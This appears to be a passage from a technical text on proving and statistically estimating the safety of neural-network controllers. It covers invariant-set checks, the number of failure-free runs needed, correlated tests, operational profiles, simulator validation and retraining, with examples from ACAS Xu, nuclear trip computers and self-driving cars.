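The state must also include the controller's memory. For ACAS Xu, this means checking every position with each of the five possible previous advisories. The steam condenser's controller has six memory values and the plant has five variables, so the invariant set would have 11 dimensions.

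The hardest part is checking every state. A tester who checks only a sample needs a reason to believe that the untested states behave similarly. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1, and that two states differing by at most $d$ in each variable lead to next states differing by at most $5d$ in each variable. If every possible state is within 0.01 of a tested one, its next state is within $5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$ of the tested state's next state. The sample then proves that every state leads into $S$ if every tested state leads to a point inside $S$ and at least 0.05 from its boundary.

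To get this close to every state, the tester needs 50 evenly spaced values per variable:

| Number of variables | States to check | Time at a million states per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 312.5 million | About 5 minutes |
| 10 | $9.8 \times 10^{16}$ | About 3,100 years |
| 11 (steam condenser and its network) | $4.9 \times 10^{18}$ | About 155,000 years |

For five variables, the check takes less computation than many simulation campaigns. But halving the required margin to 0.025 doubles the number of values per variable, which multiplies the number of states by 32. The tester also has to prove the sensitivity bound of 5, since an estimate from samples could miss a place where the network's output changes abruptly. No such bound exists where an ACAS Xu network switches from one advisory to another, so the tester has to check both advisories near each switch.

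Some sound invariant sets don't leave any margin. In the car-following example, full braking keeps $p - v^2/2B$ constant, so a car just inside the edge of $S$ stays inside but never gets 0.05 away from the edge. A sample of states cannot establish safety there, however dense it is. Teuber and colleagues had the same problem with the "do not climb" advisory, where approximation alone produced false alarms and only the exact check completed the proof.

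When a network steers from camera images, its next command depends on the picture as well as on the car's position and speed. The proof therefore also needs a model of every picture the camera could take in each state, including changes in light, weather and traffic. Without that model, the tester can't work out which states follow from a given one, and has to drive the car or simulate the drive.

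## What a set of passed trajectories justifies

When a full proof isn't feasible, a developer has to judge a network by a limited number of runs. If a lane-keeping network completes 1,000 simulated drives without leaving its lane, it may still fail on the next one, but a network that failed on one drive in ten would almost certainly have failed at least once in those 1,000.

Statistical methods can turn this reasoning into an upper limit on the probability of failure per run, which is the chance that a run drawn at random from the operational profile fails. The operational profile is the probability distribution of runs the system will meet in use.

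### How many runs without a failure

Let $R$ be the probability that a random run succeeds. If runs are independent, $n$ of them all succeed with probability $R^n$. A tester who wants confidence $c$ that the reliability is at least $R$ chooses $n$ so that a network with a reliability of exactly $R$ would pass every run with a probability of only $1-c$:

$$R^n = 1 - c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln R}.$$

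Baxter and colleagues use this formula for the CANDU trip computers, with a target of 0.9999.

| Reliability to show | Runs for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Fifty per cent confidence is weak evidence, because a computer with a reliability just below 0.9999 still has about an even chance of passing 6,932 runs. Its chance of passing 29,956 runs is only about 5 per cent. Passing all 10,000 runs that AECL planned would give 63 per cent confidence in a reliability of 0.9999, but 95 per cent confidence only that the failure probability is below 0.0003.

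If each run takes ten seconds, as many of AECL's do, 46,050 runs take a little over five days on one computer. The same number of ten-minute drives in real time takes 320 days.

Past success supports only a modest forecast. According to Strigini and Littlewood, software that has worked for some time without failure has about an even chance of working for that long again, under reasonable assumptions. One way to derive this is to treat every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. After $n$ successes, the probability of $n$ more is then $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, which is just above one half.

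### The conditions behind the formula

The number of runs means what the table suggests only under four conditions:

1. The runs are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the result of another, beyond what it reveals about the failure probability itself.
2. The tester draws the runs from the operational profile.
3. The oracle detects every failure.
4. The network and the software around it stay the same throughout.

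If the oracle detects only a fraction $d$ of failures, the tester sees a failure with probability $dp$ instead of $p$, so the upper limit on $p$ rises by a factor of $1/d$. With 3,000 passed runs and an oracle that detects 80 per cent of failures, the 95 per cent limit is 0.00125 instead of 0.001.

The formula also assumes that no run fails. A tester can decide in advance to accept one failure, but then needs about 47,400 runs instead of 29,956 to show a success probability of at least 0.9999 at 95 per cent confidence. Deciding this after seeing the failure would overstate the confidence.

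### Why frames cannot stand in for runs

Neighbouring frames tend to fail together, so the 30,000 frames in five ten-minute drives at ten frames a second do not supply the 29,956 tests in the table.

Strigini and Littlewood give several reasons why a failure is more likely just after another one (positive correlation). A failure may corrupt the software's memory, or be a sign of earlier corruption, and the memory carries over to the next frame. A computer that is too busy to finish one calculation on time is likely to be late with the next. The trajectory may also have entered a failure region, or a difficult part of the input space where failure regions are common.

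Take an extreme case in which frames come in blocks of ten, and either every frame in a block fails or none does. A tester sees 3,000 frames without a failure. Treating them as independent gives a 95 per cent limit of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

on the probability of failure per frame. But the tester has really seen only 300 independent blocks, so the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$, ten times as high. In general, correlation between test runs makes estimates of the failure probability per run too optimistic.

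Correlation in operation has the opposite effect on forecasts, so a forecast that assumes independence is too pessimistic. Suppose the tester knows the true failure probability is 0.001 per frame and wants the chance of completing 1,000 frames without failure. Assuming independence gives $0.999^{1000}$, or 37 per cent. If frames fail in blocks of ten, there are only 100 separate chances to fail, and the answer is $0.999^{100}$, or 90 per cent.

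If runs are correlated both in the test and in operation, the forecast can be too high or too low. The next table uses the 3,000 failure-free frames again, with blocks of ten in the test and blocks of different lengths in operation. It gives the lowest chance of completing 1,000 frames that is consistent with the test at 95 per cent confidence.

| Frames that fail together in operation | Forecast assuming independence | Forecast allowing for blocks |
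|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 37% | 37% |
| 20 | 37% | 61% |

The two errors cancel only when the blocks have the same length in the test and in operation. The lengths might differ if, for example, the light changed more slowly in a simulator than on a real road.

Strigini and Littlewood suggest choosing a run long enough that successive runs are independent in real operation, such as a whole mission phase for a spacecraft. The requirement should then limit the probability of failure per phase. For a car, the natural choice is a trip. The frames within a trip can be correlated in any way, because the tester counts only one result per trip.

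Whole runs can also share a cause of failure. AECL returns the inputs to normal between runs, which stops one run from affecting the next, but its 10,000 profiles are random variants of about 50 baseline profiles. If the software either handled every variant of a baseline or failed on all of them, the test would contain only about 50 independent results. The 95 per cent limit would then be 0.058, even if AECL had drawn the baselines at random. The variants exercise different sensor errors and noise, so they provide more evidence than 50 results would, but how much more depends on what causes the software to fail.

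### When operation differs from the test

A nuclear protection system must respond to several kinds of accident, and engineers may misjudge how often each one occurs. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculate how much this mistake matters when the system is tested on simulated demands (events that require it to act).

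Suppose class $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the demands in operation, and the system has passed $n_i$ tests of that class. With $\alpha = 1 - c$, these tests alone leave room for a failure probability within the class of about $\ln(1/\alpha)/n_i$. In the worst case, all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of operation. The limit for the whole system is then approximately

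$$q = \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

If the tests follow the operational profile, $p_i/n_i$ is the same for every class and the formula reduces to the ordinary limit, $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$. In an example Bishop and Povyakalo give with 3,000 failure-free tests, one class turns out to be much more common than expected.

| Class | Tests passed | Expected share of demands | Actual share |
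|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

The 95 per cent limit is 0.001 with the expected shares and 0.040 with the actual shares. Class 3 makes up 10.2 per cent of the actual profile, and its six passed tests are consistent with a failure probability of up to 39 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 4 per cent. The approximate formula gives 0.051 because it overstates the limit when a class has very few tests. The 3,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 73 tests drawn from the actual profile. A company that tested its cars in a dry city and then moved them to a snowy one could lose most of its evidence in the same way.

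Extra tests of rare classes take little effort and protect against changes in how common each class is. Adding 300 tests of class 3 would keep the limit at about 0.0023, even if any one class became ten percentage points more common than expected. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes would keep it at 0.001. The National Academies recommend a related approach for training, using datasets that divide a task into scenarios and rate the severity of possible harm in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk acceptable over a range of scenario frequencies.

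For a network in a closed loop, the tester has to define the profile in terms of starting conditions and outside disturbances, not camera images, because the images depend partly on the network's own steering.

The tester also has to know which conditions occur together. Strigini and Littlewood warn that separate distributions for each variable are not enough. A program that drew temperature and snowfall independently would simulate some snowstorms at 30 degrees Celsius and too few cold, snowy days.

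A failure probability averaged over all users can hide an area where the risk is much higher. Suppose 90 per cent of a company's drives are in an area where the failure probability is 0.0001, and 10 per cent are in one where it is 0.005. The average is 0.00059, but passengers in the worse area face more than eight times that risk. The average is enough to forecast the company's total number of failures, but a regulator who licenses each city separately needs the failure probability for each city.

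### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Testers often want more runs in conditions where they expect failures. This need not distort the estimate if they know, and correct for, how much more often they tested each condition than it occurs in operation.

Strigini and Littlewood give an example in which 1 per cent of runs belong to a difficult class. One in ten of those runs fails and no other runs fail, so the true probability of failure is 0.001. If a tester follows the profile exactly, 1,000 runs include ten from the difficult class, and there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten pass.

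Now let the tester take 100 of the 1,000 runs from that class, and suppose ten of them fail. Simply dividing failures by runs gives 0.01, which is ten times too high. The correct calculation weights the failure rate of each class by its share of operation:

$$0.01 \times \frac{10}{100} + 0.99 \times \frac{0}{900} = 0.001.$$

The typical error of this estimate is about 0.0003, compared with about 0.001 for the test that follows the profile.

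A tester can apply the same correction to single runs, a method statisticians call importance sampling. If a series of gusts $w$ has probability density $f(w)$ in operation and $g(w)$ in the test, a failure with those gusts gets the weight $f(w)/g(w)$. If the series is ten times more likely in the test than in operation, the failure counts one tenth as much.

These methods depend on a good guess about where the software is likely to fail. Strigini and Littlewood report that many accepted ways of guessing, such as looking for signs that a module is risky, have proved misleading. For very reliable software that is expected to pass every test, they consider it best to choose tests that follow the operational profile, unless failures in some conditions would be especially serious.

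Failures found by an automated search do not give a failure rate by themselves, because the search chooses each run based on earlier ones. Gradient-based searches of the simulated steam condenser always found a failure, but their success rate reflects how well they find failures, and would be the same however rarely the failing steam flows occurred in use. None of the roughly 30,000 random simulations failed. If real steam flows varied as they did in those simulations, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 0.0001 per run.

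To estimate a failure rate from a search, the tester needs to know how likely each failing run is in operation and how likely the search was to choose it. The second probability is usually unknown when the search adapts to earlier results. A common alternative is to use the search to find a dangerous class of conditions, then draw new random runs from that class and weight their results by how often those conditions occur in operation.

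Strigini and Littlewood advise leaving hand-picked tests out of the count for the same reason. A cautious tester can count just those that fail, which can only make the estimate more pessimistic.

### Miles or scenarios

Developers of self-driving cars collect evidence in two main ways. In mile-based testing, the car drives long distances and encounters situations as often as they occur in ordinary driving. In scenario-based testing, engineers test the car in situations they expect to be difficult.

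Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, treat both as ways of sampling from the same set of scenarios. Their measure is the probability of failure per scenario. If scenarios fall into $m$ types, type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of operation, and the car fails in a fraction $\theta_i$ of the scenarios of that type, it is

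$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\,\theta_i.$$

Scenario-based tests can estimate $\theta_i$, but the shares $p_i$ have to come from elsewhere, such as records of ordinary driving. Without the shares, we cannot tell whether a car that passes 99 per cent of its scenarios fails in conditions it meets every day or once in ten years.

Zhao and colleagues also ask which method leaves a car safer after engineers fix the faults they find. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario and a budget of 10,000 tests, and the car has one fault, which causes failure in 1 per cent of scenarios of one type. Scenario-based testing gives each type 100 tests, so it misses the fault with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent. Mile-based testing samples the type with the fault as often as that type occurs in operation.

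| Share of operation in the faulty type | Scenario-based tests miss the fault | Mile-based tests miss it | Expected failure probability after testing: scenarios | Miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 90% | 0.0000037 | 0.0000090 |
| 1% | 37% | 37% | 0.000037 | 0.000037 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.005% | 0.00037 | 0.00000005 |

Scenario-based testing does better than mile-based testing if the faulty scenario type is rarer than average, and worse if it is more common. Scenario-based testing would gain an advantage if engineers could guess which types were likely to contain faults and test those more.

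The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress. In Edward Adams's study of large IBM software systems, cited by Zhao and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing many such faults may improve safety less than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Reaching a coverage target does not by itself limit the remaining risk, although many teams stop scenario-based testing at that point. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much risk the assessors will accept. They don't specify an acceptable level of risk or whether it should apply to a scenario, a trip or a mission.

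Once someone has set a limit on the probability of failure, the formula for failure-free runs can serve as a stopping rule. For a limit of 0.001 per scenario at 95 per cent confidence, the tester stops after 2,995 failure-free scenarios drawn from the operational profile. If engineers instead choose the number of tests for each scenario type, they can use Bishop and Povyakalo's formula. With 100 equally common types, each type needs about 30 failure-free tests, again about 3,000 in total.

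### When the runs are simulated

A simulated run gives direct evidence only about how the network behaves in the simulator. To relate simulated results to behavior on the road, Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates in the two settings. A simulator passes their test if the two estimated rates differ by less than a chosen tolerance with a chosen confidence.

In their invented example, the tolerance is 0.02, the confidence is 95 per cent, and a near miss counts as a failure.

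| Tests | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on the road | 17 | 0.034 | – |
| 2,000 simulated | 45 | 0.0225 | 83% |
| 4,000 simulated | 102 | 0.0255 | 91% |
| 2,000 with an improved simulator | 58 | 0.029 | Just over 95% |

After the improved simulator passes, the tester runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 0.0283, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.0269 to 0.0298. This interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road tests alone give an interval of about 0.018 to 0.050 for the road, and simulation can narrow it only if there is independent evidence that the simulator is accurate.

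The comparison is even less informative when failures are rare. If the car's true probability of failing a road test is 0.0001, there is a 95 per cent chance that 500 road tests contain no failures. A simulator in which the car never fails would then match the road data. The failure rates can also be equal even though the failures differ, for example if the car brakes too late in the simulator and misjudges bends on the road.

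Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a failed comparison as a useful warning but a passed one as weak evidence. Confidence in a simulator also has to come from its physical models and the quality of its development. They suggest repeating the comparison as cars in service produce more data. They note that a danger missing from the simulator matters much more than a simulated failure that never happens on the road.

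### Reliability of learned classifiers and controllers

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) adapt these methods to neural networks in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. To estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input, they divide the input space into small cells, estimate the fraction of inputs that the network mislabels in each, and weight each fraction by how often inputs fall in that cell during operation.

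The method needs the distribution of inputs, which is hard to learn for images. For an underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues first compressed each 256-by-256-pixel image into eight numbers. They also assume that inputs within a cell are spread evenly and should all have the same label.

This is a single-point measure. Dong and colleagues link it to a requirement on the whole mission, such as keeping a safe distance from underwater equipment, through a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can combine to cause an accident. But the probability of mislabelling an image does not determine how many mislabelled images come in a row. The assessment also leaves out the timing of detections and the tracking of objects from frame to frame.

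In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the probability of a crash per random initial state, so each run is a whole trajectory. They divide the starting states into small sets and use reachability analysis to enclose every trajectory that begins in each set. If the enclosure touches an obstacle, the set counts as unsafe. The estimated crash probability is the total share of operation that starts in unsafe sets.

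One test of this method used an underwater robot that docks in a cage, with 500 sets of starting states. The estimate was more pessimistic than one from ordinary simulation because the enclosures over-approximate the states the robot can reach. With an existing analysis tool, the enclosures grew so fast that almost every set appeared unsafe. An improved version of the tool kept them smaller and cut the average computing time from 129 to 7 seconds.

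The method requires a complete model of the robot and its surroundings and becomes slow for larger problems. The researchers checked only a sample of the possible sets, so the final figure is still a statistical estimate.

### Very small failure probabilities

To show a failure probability below one in a million per drive at 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs almost three million drives without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is 57 years of driving. A thousand computers could simulate them in three weeks, but the simulation would have to be accurate enough to support the claim.

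Suppose the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs once in 100,000 drives, and the network always fails in it. This omission adds only 1 per cent to a claimed limit of one failure in a thousand drives, but it makes the true failure probability at least ten times a claimed limit of one in a million. Strigini and Littlewood conclude that even a very long test without failures would not justify claims as strong as the second, because nobody can be equally confident in the operational profile.

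Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns. Strigini and Littlewood analyse data that John Musa collected at Bell Labs while engineers tested and repaired a program. After 6,380 seconds of testing, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After nearly twelve times as much testing (74,364 seconds), the estimate was less than four times as long (1,054 seconds).

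Testing can still rule out serious unreliability. A synchronisation fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch had a more than 1 in 100 chance of occurring on each mission. A test of 299 realistic missions would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of revealing it.

Other evidence can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose reachability analysis proves that the system is safe for 90 per cent of the operational profile. To keep the overall failure probability below 0.0001, the tester has to show only that the failure probability in the remaining 10 per cent is below 0.001. That takes 2,995 runs from the unproved part instead of 29,956 from the whole profile. The saving holds only if the model behind the proof and the 90 per cent figure are both correct. Such proofs are rarely available for large camera networks. The National Academies judge that methods for verifying networks are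 orders of magnitude behind the perception models now in use.

Engineers can also use Bayesian statistics to combine test results with earlier knowledge, such as experience with similar systems. Zhao and colleagues consider this a promising way to support stronger claims, but finding prior knowledge that justifies a particular starting probability for a self-driving car is an unsolved problem.

### What standards and regulators ask for

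IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control and protection systems, recommends statistical testing. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, its conditions for systems that rarely have to act include three of the four above: tests that match the distribution of demands in operation, independent runs and an adequate way to detect failures. It also requires more than 100 tests, with no failures.

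Nuclear protection systems can meet these conditions fairly well. Their software returns to the same initial state after each trip, and the oracle is simple because every simulated accident should cause a trip. In the UK, a nuclear plant's safety case must give a figure for the probability that the protection system fails on demand. For Sizewell B, the regulator required an independent programme to build confidence in the computer-based system, which included running 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. If all 5,000 passed and the conditions held, the confidence in that claim would be 99.3 per cent.

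A driving network is further from these conditions, partly because the right response is often a matter of judgement. ISO 34502, published in 2022, is an international framework for evaluating the safety of automated driving through scenarios. Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing, as developers now practise it, will have limited value in a formal safety argument until they also estimate the remaining risk.

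Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. For learned components, Dong, Huang and colleagues suggest requiring a system to be at least as safe as the people or conventional machines it replaces. Their underwater vehicle would have to be compared with human divers and remotely operated robots, but they found few records of how often those fail. Developers of driving systems have far more data on human accidents, but the data are usually recorded as accidents per mile, and Zhao and colleagues ask whether they can be converted into a limit per scenario.

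### After retraining

Developers retrain networks often, and it is unclear how much of the old evidence applies to each new version. In some safety-critical fields, including nuclear power, assessors treat any changed program as a new one because the change could have introduced faults of unknown effect, so the count of failure-free runs restarts from zero.

Strigini and Littlewood suggest that in conventional software, clear boundaries between modules can help keep evidence about unchanged modules valid when others change. Retraining a neural network usually changes parameters throughout it, and so rarely leaves any part of it unchanged. The software around the network stays the same, but it may receive different inputs from the retrained network.

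| Evidence from the old version | Use after retraining |
|---|---|
| Profile of routes, weather and traffic | Still valid unless the system's use changes |
| Checks of the simulator | Still valid for the states they covered; the new network may reach others |
| Proof that every controller obeying a certain rule is safe | Still valid, but the new network needs a fresh check against the rule |
| Starting states and disturbances that caused failures | Worth running again as a quick check |
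| Images recorded while the old network steered | Realistic, but they show states that the old network reached |
| Number of failure-free runs | Starts again from zero |

Precomputed trajectories for a shutdown system are also reusable, since they are valid for any version up to its first trip.

Repeating the runs that failed before helps testers check whether a repair worked, but passing them does not count towards the new total. If developers retrain a network until it passes a fixed set of runs, they have chosen the network partly because it suits that set. The formula applies only if the tester draws new runs from the operational profile after training has finished.

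Testing successive versions until one passes also raises the chance of releasing a system that misses its reliability target. Suppose a company tests each new version with fresh runs at 95 per cent confidence and releases the first one that passes. If ten successive versions all fall just short of the target, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, the company needs about 99.5 per cent confidence for each version. For a reliability of 0.9999, that means about 53,000 failure-free runs per version instead of 29,956.
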